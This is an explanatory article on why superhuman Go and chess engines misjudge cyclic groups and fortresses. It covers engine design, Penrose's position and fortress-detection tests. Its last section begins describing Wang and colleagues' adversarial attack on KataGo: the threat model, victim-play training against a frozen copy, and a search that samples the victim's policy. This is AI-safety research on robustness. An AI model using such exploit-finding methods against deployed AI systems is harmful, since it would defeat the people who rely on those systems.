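# Human concepts that superhuman Go and chess engines fail to grasp: cyclic groups and fortresses

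## How the engines work, and what cyclic groups and fortresses are

Go and chess engines are programs that play these two board games, and for years the best of them have played better than any human. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, date the "digital period" of chess from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won its rematch against the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, opens with that match.

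Engines of this strength still misjudge some positions that an ordinary club player reads correctly. Researchers have looked most closely at cyclic groups in Go and fortresses in chess. A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed loop. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break down.

### Go: liberties, eyes and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and takes all its stones off the board. Most rule sets forbid suicide, a move that leaves the player's own stones without liberties, but a move that captures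 stones is exempt because removing them creates a liberty. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computer Go mostly uses, the player with the higher total of stones on the board and surrounded empty points wins.

The ko rule stops a player from recreating the position that followed their own previous move. Without it, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. Superko extends the ban to every earlier position in the game. A weaker player may start with handicap stones already on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes nine handicap stones as an enormous advantage, with which a human professional would almost always beat any opponent, human or machine.

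Whether a group survives usually depends on its eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group encloses. *Living Groups*, a tutorial from the online Go server KGS, shows why a group with two eyes is permanently safe. The opponent can fill in everything outside, but a stone in either eye is suicide while the other stays open, and the opponent cannot fill both at once. *Eyespace Values in Go*, a mathematical paper, calls a group statically alive if the opponent could not capture any of it even with an unlimited run of consecutive moves. Two real eyes make a group statically alive, but one real eye and one false eye ordinarily do not. *False eyes and snakes*, a collection of worked examples, defines an eye as false if the opponent can reduce part of the group to a single liberty and so force its owner to fill the eye in.

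A cyclic group is a connected group that loops round and joins itself, enclosing other stones. A small one takes ten stones:

```
. . . . . .
. X X X X .
. X O . X .
. X X X X .
. . . . . .
```

X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point. The black ring has fourteen liberties on the outside and one on the inside, and its shape alone does not make it safe. Black can capture the white stone by playing beside it, which leaves the ring with one eye. If White then fills the fourteen outside points while Black plays elsewhere, White can capture all eleven black stones by playing in the eye. To judge a larger ring, one likewise counts each of its liberties and eyes once.

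Rings have one unusual advantage, which is that false eyes can keep them alive. False eyes normally fail because enemy stones beside them cut the group in two, and each half then needs its own eyes. In a ring, the halves may still be connected around the rest of the ring. For example, two arcs of black stones may form a ring by meeting at two empty points, each of which looks like a false eye from its immediate surroundings. White can play at neither point, since each arc would still have the other point as a liberty, so the group lives without an ordinary eye. Go players count the arcs as one group, because White cannot effectively separate them, and call the shape a two-headed dragon.

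*False eyes and snakes* notes that few professional games depend on whether a group with an eye that looks false up close lives. It lists five games with circular groups, played between 1967 and 2019. In the first, a cup final between Kang Cheolmin and Yoon Kihyun, a white group lived with one real eye and three false ones because it formed a circle. The last is the 2019 Ryusei final between Ueno Asami and Ichiriki Ryo.

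David Wu, who wrote KataGo, the Go engine at the centre of this research, posts on Go forums as lightvector. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he told other players that the engines' difficulty was with groups that wrap back on themselves, and linked it to the two-headed dragon. He ruled out ko and capturing races (fights in which two neighbouring groups without two eyes each try to fill the other's liberties first) as the cause, though engines can go wrong in those for other reasons. By his account, the networks cope with stones that loop round a single small eye but go wrong when the loop is large.

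### Chess: fortresses and the rules for draws

Chess players measure material on a scale that Tang and colleagues trace to the Modenese School of the eighteenth century: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, and nine for a queen. A large lead in material usually wins, except against a fortress, which is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break. The game is then a draw.

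The easiest fortress to check has four pieces. White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a dark-squared bishop. Black has only a king, but it stands on a8, the light corner square where the pawn would have to promote. White is four points ahead but cannot win, because Black can keep moving the king out of the corner and back. To stop this, White would have to attack a8 while the black king is outside it. The bishop cannot attack a light square, and a pawn on the a-file attacks only squares on the b-file, so only the white king could do it, from a7, b7 or b8. But the black king is already on one of those squares, and all three touch one another, so the white king cannot stand on either of the other two, because kings may not be adjacent. If the pawn advances to a8, the black king takes it. If White covers every square around the corner while the black king is in it, Black has no legal move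 and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

Endgame books call this the wrong rook pawn, and Gioachino Greco composed a study on it in 1623. If White's bishop were light-squared instead, and the king near enough to help, White would normally win.

Other fortresses stretch across the whole board. In a 1912 problem by W. E. Rudolph, White sacrifices the last of its pieces to build an unbroken wall of pawns. Black ends up two rooks and a bishop ahead but cannot break through, as long as White moves the king back and forth behind the wall and declines every piece Black offers as bait. The Penrose position, a 2017 puzzle named after the physicist Roger Penrose, combines a similar locked structure with an even more extreme material imbalance.

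The laws of chess contain no rule about fortresses. Unless the players agree to a draw, what ends the game is a rule about lack of progress. FIDE's *Article 9*, from the laws of the international chess federation, lets a player claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, with the same side to move and the same moves available. It allows the same claim when each player has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After a fifth repetition, or seventy-five such moves by each side, the game is a draw with no claim needed. (In Go, superko forbids the kind of repetition that chess rewards with half a point.)

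An engine may therefore have to search a hundred single moves ahead, counting both sides, to prove that a position is a fortress, and further if the attacker has spare pawn moves, because every pawn move restarts the count. When few pieces are left, engines can look up the answer in a tablebase, a precomputed table of perfect play. The corner fortress therefore gives them no trouble, but Rudolph's wall has far too many pieces for any such table.

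### Engines in the style of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from scratch, gave its name to one of the two main engine designs. KataGo follows it in Go, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero follows it in chess. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe its parts in detail. At the centre is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, which takes in a position *s* and puts out two things:

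$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy *p* is a list of probabilities, one for each move, that rates how promising the moves are. The value *v* is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result of the game.

The engine could play straight from the policy, but it plays much better after Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the position on the board and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move

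$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + U(s,a) \,\right], \qquad U(s,a) = C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value of the positions the search has found beneath the move. *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and *C*(*s*) is an exploration rate that grows slowly as the search goes on. *Q* favours moves that have done well, and *U* favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it once, and updates the average of every move along the path with the new value. In a match, the engine then plays the move with the most visits. Visits are also the usual measure of how much an engine has searched.

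The search depends heavily on the network, as a small example shows. Suppose that only two moves are in play and that *C* is 1. The policy gives the first move a probability of 0.6, and its average value has settled at 0.5. The second has a probability of 0.01, no visits yet and a starting *Q* of zero. The search will not try the second move until the position has had about 2,600 visits. If that move is the only good one, a shorter search will miss it. Errors in the network's value estimates can also affect the search. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, averaging a thousand of those estimates preserves the error until some line runs deep enough to reach the end of the game or a position that the network judges correctly.

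The network learns by self-play, from games against itself that begin with random weights. To get some variety, AlphaZero chooses the first thirty moves of each training game by lot, with the more visited moves likelier to come up. Each finished game supplies a result *z* (−1, 0 or 1), and each position in it supplies π, the distribution of moves that the search arrived at. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

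$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

The first term trains the value to match the actual result, and the second trains the policy to match the search's choices. Since the search plays better than the policy alone, copying it improves the network without any human games, and the better network then improves the next search.

KataGo refines this method by also training its network to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training. The network also receives a few hand-made inputs, such as a map of the stones that a standard capturing sequence called a ladder would catch. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they studied had learned from about 57 million games, but nearly all the positions in those games were ones that arise when two copies of KataGo are both trying to win.

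### Stockfish

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, uses an older method. It works backwards from positions several moves ahead to evaluate each current move, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta search makes this practical by skipping moves that cannot change the result. Suppose White has one move that keeps the game level, and the engine finds that a second move lets Black win a rook. It can skip Black's other replies to the second move, since White would not play it anyway. The result is the same as that of a full search, and when the engine tries good moves first, it visits only about the square root of the full number of positions. Stockfish also skips lines that merely look unpromising, which lets it search deeper at the risk of missing a good move.

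The engine scores the position at the end of each line in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means White is ahead by about two pawns. For most of Stockfish's history, the score came from formulas that programmers wrote by hand. These gave way to NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that computer shogi programmers introduced in 2018. The network is small, and because a move changes only a few of its inputs, the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. Tang and colleagues credit NNUE with returning Stockfish to the top of computer chess in 2020, after AlphaZero had beaten it. The Stockfish project removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1.

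Stockfish evaluates each position quickly and searches an immense number of them, while KataGo makes a slower, richer evaluation and refines it with a modest search. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. KataGo is already far beyond human strength when it examines 4,096 positions for a whole move.

### How strong they are

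Players and engines alike carry Elo ratings, which turn results into a scale. If A has the rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, 0.64 with a 100-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared directly.

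Wang and colleagues estimated the rating of the strongest KataGo network of 2022 on the scale used for human Go professionals, where the world's best player then stood at 3845. Playing from the policy alone, with no search, the network rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With eight simulations per move it rated about 3063, within the world's top 500, and with 512 it rated about 4500. The rating formula predicts that the best human would score about two points in a hundred games against the 512-simulation version. These ratings are extrapolated through a chain of engine matches, but that version would still be ahead if they were off by a few hundred points, and newer KataGo networks are stronger. Search is also important in chess, where Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero loses about 1,000 Elo points when it plays from the policy alone.

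Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3692, against an estimated 2747 for the first Stockfish. Tang and colleagues calculate that the first version should win no games in a 100-game match between them. Even on old or low-end hardware, Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger still in the Stockfish project's own tests.

All these figures describe average results in ordinary games, so an engine rated 4500 can still play dreadfully in positions that hardly ever arise. The figures also depend on strength being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. But Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo and loses to human amateurs.

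### Three senses of grasping a concept

An engine can "grasp" fortresses or cyclic groups in three separate senses, and it may do so in one sense but not in another.

Checking whether an engine chooses the right move is the easiest test of whether it grasps a concept, but often the weakest evidence. In the corner fortress, Black seldom has more than a few legal moves, so an engine could pick a correct one every time while still scoring the position as lost for Black, at four pawns down.

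An engine may give the right evaluation, which is a score close to zero for a fortress or, in Go, a low chance of winning for the player whose ring is doomed. In the games that Wang and colleagues collected, KataGo typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost its cyclic group. An engine can also reach a correct score for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Late in a fortress, the search can reach the fifty-move limit, so the score drops to zero even though the wall has not changed.

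In the most demanding sense, an engine grasps a concept only if it finds both the right move and the right evaluation, and still does so when the position is varied. Some variations should not change the evaluation. If the corner fortress is moved to the other side of the board, with the black king on the dark square h8 and a light-squared bishop for White, the position is still a draw. Other variations, such as giving White the opposite bishop, should reverse the evaluation. An engine that has only stored particular positions, or a feature that usually goes with them, will eventually fail on one kind of variation or the other.

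In all three senses the answer depends on how much the engine searches. A network may misjudge a ring at a single visit while the full engine gets it right after a million, because the search has corrected an error that the network still makes. Varying an attack can also show that a fix is narrow. After the KataGo project added positions from one attack to the training games, Wang and colleagues found that the engine learned to withstand that attack but then lost to a retrained attacker that used cyclic groups slightly differently.

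## Chess positions that people judge correctly and engines do not

### Penrose's position

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position as a public challenge. Roger Penrose had composed it to defeat computers while staying easy for people, in support of his view that the human mind does something no computer can do. White is to move:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
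6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Capital letters mark White's pieces and small letters mark Black's. Black is 29 points ahead (a queen, two rooks, three bishops and an extra pawn), yet the position is a draw.

Black's queen, rooks and pawns block one another on the left of the board, and the white pawn on c6 guards b7, the only empty square beside the black king, so Black can move only the three bishops. They are all on dark squares and White's four pawns are on light ones, so the bishops have nothing to capture, and they can't check a king that stays on light squares. White moves the king back and forth between e2 and d1 until the fifty-move rule ends the game. The position stops being a draw only if White captures a rook, which frees the pieces behind it, or pushes the c6 pawn, which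 leaves b7 unguarded.

People quickly see that White cannot lose. In *chess position by roger penrose*, the international master Shah thought this obvious to any decent player. Penrose's explanation, reprinted in Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020), adds that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king cannot capture them. The Institute announced that White might even win. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives a seven-move line in which White does, but only because Black helps.

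The engines of the day evaluated the position as a win for Black. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still had White 28 pawns behind after five minutes. Frederic Friedel's ChessBase article gives Black's advantage as 31.72 pawns in Fritz 13 and 24.91 in Houdini 5. When Friedel removed two of Black's three bishops, Fritz found the draw within seconds, but when he removed only one, it did not find the draw in any reasonable time. Zahavy and colleagues later reported that a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, also found the draw when Black had one bishop and missed it when Black had two.

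The Institute's explanation was that three bishops force a computer to search more positions than all the computing power on earth could handle. That is true of a search that follows one line of moves after another, but few distinct positions can arise. Black's bishops share 26 free dark squares, which allows 2,600 arrangements, and White's king needs two squares. A program could list all 5,200 placements in well under a second. It could then prove the draw by checking that no Black move leads out of the list and that White always has a move that stays in it, but chess engines do not search this way.

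### Why more search does not help

In Penrose's position, every line of bishop moves and careful king moves that Stockfish searches ends with the same material and the same locked pawns. The evaluation therefore gives each line a score near 28, and choosing the best line still gives a score near 28. Searching deeper makes the lines longer, but they end in the same kind of position.

A zero can enter the calculation only through the drawing rules. Engines score a repeated position as a draw, but the search assumes that Black will choose the move with the highest score. Black therefore avoids repetition by moving the bishops to squares they have not yet used, which again scores 28. A single bishop has only 26 arrangements to go through, which is probably why removing bishops helped both Fritz and Stockfish.

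The fifty-move rule also gives a score of zero, but only after 100 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). Houdini had searched to a depth of 34 when it gave its score, and the director of the Penrose Institute said that Fritz had looked 20 moves ahead, or 40 half-moves. Even if an engine had to consider only two moves at each turn, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> lines to the limit, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Searching them at 500 million positions a second would take some 80 trillion years. Engines save work by storing the scores of positions they have already searched, but those scores are just as wrong.

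Every capture or pawn move postpones the fifty-move limit. One of Zahavy and colleagues' experiments may show the effect. They started from the version with two bishops, which Stockfish misjudged, and replaced one bishop with three pawns of the same total value. Stockfish then correctly evaluated the position as a draw. When they added a fourth pawn behind the other three, Stockfish again evaluated it as a win for Black. They suggest that engines misjudge positions above some threshold of material. But the fourth pawn also gives Black more pawn moves to postpone the limit, so either explanation could account for the result.

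Monte Carlo tree search has the same difficulty, because it too corrects a wrong evaluation only when some line reaches a position that shows the true result. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives examples from endgames with few enough pieces for tablebases to provide the correct result. In one, Leela preferred a drawing move until about 2,200 simulations, when the tree became deep enough to confirm that another move won and that move's average value rose sharply. In another, the correction took about 12,000 simulations. In a fortress, the search finds no such line until the fifty-move limit comes within reach, so an engine like Leela depends heavily on its network recognizing the draw at the outset.

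### When a wrong score costs half a point

White has seven legal moves in Penrose's position. The four king moves, all to light squares, draw, while the two rook captures and the pawn push lose. Datta writes in *CHESS#1244* that an engine playing White will find the drawing moves flawlessly while scoring the position as lost. It does not need to recognise the blockade to do this, because the losing moves let Black's pieces out, and the search can soon detect that White's position collapses. The engine prefers the king moves because they keep White only 28 pawns behind in its evaluation, although the correct evaluation is a draw.

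Inside a fortress, this kind of error often does no harm, because the attacker has no win to miss and the defender may need only to move pieces back and forth. It does harm earlier, when a player can still choose whether to enter the fortress. Arshak Petrosian faced that choice against László Hazai in a 1970 junior tournament. Hazai, who was strategically lost, moved his queen to b6, where a white knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and Hazai's pawn recaptured, closing the queenside. A few moves later Hazai gave up a pawn to seal the kingside as well, leaving Petrosian with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through.

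In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) report that all the leading engines of the time took the queen. White could instead win slowly by leaving the queen alone, bringing the king to a4, manoeuvring the knight to b3 and capturing the pawn on a5. Nine years later, when Stockfish 13 was current, Copeland still expected a reader's engine to take the queen (*10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*).

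An engine can make the same mistake when it is defending. Friedel thought Penrose's position was a poor test because engines hold the draw regardless, and he offered a study he had first published in 1992. In it, White is eight pawns down and can draw only by sacrificing more material. He wrote that engines choose the wrong plan and lose.

An engine can even lose a fortress position in which it has more material. Copeland describes a three-minute game in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, locked the position against the engine Rybka and then twice gave up a rook for a lesser piece. Rybka could not use its extra material. Because it scored its position as winning, it gave up a pawn to avoid a draw as the fifty-move limit approached, and Nakamura broke through and won. When the fifty-move rule finally brings a draw score of zero into the search, an engine that wrongly scores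 its position as winning has a reason to play a rash move.

### Two fortresses that Stockfish missed and Leela built

Most of the engines in these examples are old, but two games between much newer engines show that the problem persisted and that it affects engines differently.

Stockfish played White against Leela Chess Zero in a Classical Cup 4 match in April 2025. After its 47th move, it was attacking Black's king, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and was about to win another pawn. Stockfish scored the position as a practically certain win. Leela then captured on f5 with its queen and let a white pawn recapture. It moved its bishop to f6 and its rook to e7, which left White's queen and rooks no way into Black's position. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), people can readily see this fortress.

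Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves. It placed its rooks on e1 and e4 and its queen on f3, while Leela moved its king to d8 and its knight to f8. On move 83 Stockfish sacrificed a rook on e5, the only real attempt to win. After the exchanges its queen faced a black bishop that covered every entry square. The game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

The other game is number 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship Rapid tournament. Leela was using a network with 190 million adjustable weights that Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. From a lost position, Leela reached a fortress and drew. At one point, when only one move, king to g7, held the draw, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored the game at +7. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. By Monroe and Chalmers' rough conversion, a score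 of +3 means a winning chance above 99%.

They then gave the position to their largest network, which is closely related to the one that had played. Without any search, it put 92.8% of its policy on the king move and estimated a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. This single evaluation was closer to the truth than Stockfish's result after 11 billion evaluations.

Another example suggests that the network responds to the structure of a position as well as to the material. In another game against Stockfish, Leela pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. The large network's policy gives this move a probability of 37%. Without White's pawn on b2, the trap no longer works, and the probability falls to under 5%. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also falls, from 40% to 17%, even though White has one pawn fewer.

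An engine built the fortress in both fortress games, so it is too broad to claim that engines cannot understand fortresses. Stockfish's combination of a fast evaluation and a very deep search failed in these games. But Monroe and Chalmers chose their positions to show what their networks do well, and two games are little evidence of how Leela handles fortresses in general.

Leela is also weak in some positions that should suit Stockfish's method better. *Chess AI* (2021) tested it on a difficult endgame study with a forced checkmate, which begins with a knight check and later requires the side behind in material to sacrifice a bishop. Leela had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of them on a different first move, a knight capture, and 7.4% on the check. Its policy had rated the capture at 15.8% and the check at 7.4%, and the benefit of the sacrifice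 appears only once the search reaches the checkmate.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares the two engines on endgames whose results are known. It concludes that Stockfish is better at winning positions and Leela at drawn ones. In every category of four-piece endgame, Leela's network turned fewer draws into losses than Stockfish's. The pattern was weaker with five pieces, where Stockfish did better on draws in four of the six categories. Both engines played at reduced strength with little or no search, so these results reflect their evaluations more than the full programs.

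### Tests on sets of fortresses

Guid and Bratko wanted a way to spot fortresses that would work with any engine. They observed that in a winning position, deeper search normally finds more to win, so the score climbs. In a fortress the attacker can't make progress, so the score should stop rising. Several different moves should also get almost the same score, since none of them helps the attacker break through.

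Rybka and Houdini were tested at depths from 2 to 20 half-moves on twelve positions that the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky had classed as fortresses in his endgame manual. In all twelve, the scores levelled off beyond some depth. In Hazai's finished fortress, for example, Rybka put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth. That score was badly wrong, but its failure to grow with depth was a sign of a fortress, and anyone running an engine in 2012 could have seen it.

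A flat score does not prove that a position is a fortress, as two of Guid and Bratko's examples show. An early version of Rybka gave the same score, 4.92, to every winning position with a king and rook against a bare king when it searched at least four half-moves ahead. Because the scores did not distinguish better positions from worse ones, it moved aimlessly. Searching ten half-moves ahead, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that began 16 moves from mate. The other example is a position that looks like a fortress and has flat scores, but White can break through by sacrificing two pawns. Rybka did not suggest the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, which takes far longer, the sacrifice ranked first at a depth of 17.

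They therefore recommend treating a flat score as an alarm, then checking all the legal moves for one whose score keeps rising, even if it starts low. This is useful advice for correspondence players, who have days for each move. But all twelve test positions were fortresses, so the experiment did not measure how often the method raises false alarms, and a program that used the method in play would need that rate.

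Guid and Bratko also thought Monte Carlo tree search might be able to detect fortresses. In 2021 Hedinn Steingrimsson, an Icelandic grandmaster, tested Leela on fortress positions that he altered by adding or removing pieces. This is a stricter test than a set of unrelated positions, because a player who understands why a fortress holds will still call it a draw if the attacker gets an extra bishop on the wrong colour, while an engine that mostly counts material will change its evaluation. In one of his positions, White reaches a set-up where two black bishops cannot drive the king away from its pawns. Zahavy and colleagues later borrowed this position, and they cite his work as evidence that Leela still misjudges some positions.

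Steingrimsson also found that what the network learns to predict can matter more than its size. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, which he wrote with Czech, Blüml and others, summarizes his finding that networks with two additional outputs did better on his fortresses than much larger networks without them. One output gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The other predicts how many moves the game has left, which Leela's developers had added to help it finish off won endgames.

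The split matters because the ordinary value is only a difference,

$$v = W - L$$

where *W* is the chance of a win and *L* the chance of a loss. A dead draw and a wild position that either side will win with equal probability both come out as *v* = 0. With separate outputs, the network has to tell them apart in training. Monroe and Chalmers' network, which gave its fortress a 76.3% chance of a draw, has the same kind of output.

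### Crystal and Stockfish's testing rule

Programmers can also write fortress detection into an engine by hand, as Joseph Ellis did in Crystal, a Stockfish derivative for analysing difficult positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Crystal*, the engine also prunes less aggressively than Stockfish, to fix some rare cases in which the search overlooks important lines.

Zahavy and colleagues tested Crystal 4.1 and two versions of Stockfish on 53 positions, most of them fortresses and blockades, including Penrose's. They counted a position as solved if the engine's score after the search was close to the true result. The table shows the share each engine solved.

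| Time per position | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30% | 42% | 54% |
| 20 minutes | 32% | 57% | 58% |

With two minutes, Crystal gets about six more positions right than Stockfish 15, but with twenty minutes it gets one more. Crystal's changes seem to help it find the right answer sooner rather than solve many positions that Stockfish never would. The test does not show how much of the lead comes from the fortress code and how much from the less aggressive pruning.

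Reports from 2017 no longer describe current engines exactly. Stockfish 8, the version that rated White 28 pawns behind in Penrose's position, solved about a third of the set. Stockfish 15, with 16 processor threads and twenty minutes per position, solved more than half, and newer major versions have since been released. Copeland also warned that results on his ten positions would vary with the engine and the depth of search. But Stockfish 15 still failed on more than 40% of the set, while it solved over 99% of a collection of ordinary hard puzzles. In April 2025, after all of these tests, Stockfish misjudged a fortress under match conditions in its game against Leela.

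Fortress detection is not standard in Stockfish, largely because of how its developers choose changes. They accept a new idea only if it does well over thousands of test games between the modified program and the existing one. They measure whole versions the same way, and Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over Stockfish 15 in self-play. This method has served the engine very well, but under it a change that solves a rare problem earns almost no credit.

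A rough calculation suggests how little fortress code might add to an engine's strength. Suppose the code saved half a point once in every thousand games. The engine's expected score against its old version would rise from 0.5 to 0.5005, or about a third of an Elo point. If half of the games were draws, it would take some two million games to distinguish that gain from luck with reasonable confidence. If the extra code slowed the search even slightly, points lost in other games could cancel the gain.

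It is less clear that such code must weaken an engine. In April 2020 Crystal's developer, jhellis3 (2020), wrote in *Crystal Update* that his latest version had improved without any apparent loss in playing strength, and perhaps with a small gain. But that was his own impression of a whole release, in which the fortress code changed only slightly. Stockfish's developers would still want evidence that such code wins games.

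### How common the errors are

Penrose composed his position so that computers would misjudge it, Copeland collected ten that they misjudge, and Zahavy and colleagues built their set to be hard for them. One such position is enough to prove that an engine makes the error, because anyone can verify the draw. But a 43% failure rate on positions chosen for their difficulty doesn't measure how often the engine makes errors in ordinary games.

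For very small endgames, researchers can measure directly how often an engine errs. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with perfect play in the three- and four-piece endgames they studied. In the 4.7 million positions with a king and pawn on each side, the network alone chose a move that changed the result in 20,884. With 400 simulations, that number fell to 423, about one in 11,000. In the three-piece endgames, 400 simulations removed every mistake. These figures cover all kinds of error, and only in very small positions. Penrose's position has 17 pieces, too many for tablebases, which stop at about seven.

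It is hard to define what counts as a fortress on a full board. In 2021 Steingrimsson, posting as Stein, asked other computer-chess enthusiasts in *Formal definition of fortresses* whether anyone had defined the term formally. The programmer H. G. Muller replied that in endgame tables he counts any draw that needs neither perpetual check nor a forced gain of material. That definition works where a table already lists which positions are draws, but for Hazai's fortress someone first has to prove the draw.

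Sampling positions from ordinary games avoids the bias of hand-picking them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a test on 400,000 positions from a database of chess games. The test compares Leela's evaluation of each position with its evaluation of an equivalent one, such as the mirror image, so the testers don't need to know the right answer. This method would miss many fortress errors, though, because an engine that scores a fortress at +7 on both boards is consistent.

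Engine tournaments may be a better source, because they record each engine's score move by move. One could search for drawn games in which one engine reported a score above +3 for at least fifty moves, which would include game 189. A person would still have to check each game, because in some of them the score will have been correct and the engine will have spoiled a won position.

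## Adversaries trained to beat KataGo

Chess players either composed the positions that engines misjudge or noticed them in games. In Go, a program found a comparable weakness by playing about a million games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues built this program. They released a first version of their work in 2022 and the published version in 2023.

The idea for the project came from a composed board position similar to one in the paper, where Black has several separate columns of stones and White has a large group to their right. If White plays between two columns, Black should join them at once. Otherwise, Black can join any two. The columns eventually form a wall that captures the white group. A beginner can follow this rule, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. KataGo might never let such a position arise in a real game, so the team set out to train a program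 that starts from an empty board and leads KataGo into mistakes through ordinary play.

There were good reasons to expect adversaries trained to beat KataGo to fail. In self-play, KataGo plays against copies of itself that benefit from its mistakes, so training should remove any weakness that is easy to find. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Many amateurs and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, and the team knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses.

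Game theorists measure how far a player falls short of that ideal by its exploitability. For a fixed player *V*, this is

$$\text{exploitability}(V) = \max_A u(A,V) - u^*$$

where *u*(*A*,*V*) is the expected score of an opponent *A* against *V*, and *u*\* is the score between two perfect players. If the players take each colour equally often, *u*\* is one half. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, which has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, but any actual opponent sets a lower bound. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, when the highest possible figure is 0.5.

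### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays by the normal rules and can only place stones or pass. Its only advantage is access to a copy of the victim's network, which it can query for the policy and value of any position without seeing the weights. The victim stays fixed, so it never learns from its losses. Anyone who downloads KataGo can meet these conditions.

Wang and colleagues tracked how much compute the adversary used as well as its win rate, because one could beat KataGo by training a stronger engine for longer, which would reveal no particular weakness. For the same reason, they wanted to find a third player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary.

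This is a stricter test than editing the board. Around the same time, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to a position. But KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the edited record implied KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

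### Training against a fixed opponent

The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, a method that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

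A network with random weights loses practically every game against an opponent of professional strength, and it learns little from results that are almost always the same. KataGo's extra training task of predicting who will own each point helped, because a network can learn that from lost games too. The team also began with weaker victims. The KataGo project publishes checkpoints, which are snapshots of its network from throughout its training. The adversary started against an early checkpoint and moved to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%.

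Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, the team made the victim harder to beat by letting it search. In the longer of the two main training runs, they raised the victim's visits in steps from 1 to 131,072. For most of this stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the next increase.

### Searching with the victim's own moves

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the engine's own network to predict the opponent's replies. That works in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the engine, but it would give the adversary a poor forecast of KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search walks down the tree:

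$$a \;\begin{cases} = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a)+U(s,a)\,] & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\ \sim p_{\text{victim}}(s) & \text{if the victim is to move} \end{cases}$$

On its own turns, the adversary still uses the usual formula, except that the averages leave out the victim's positions unless the game is over. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy.

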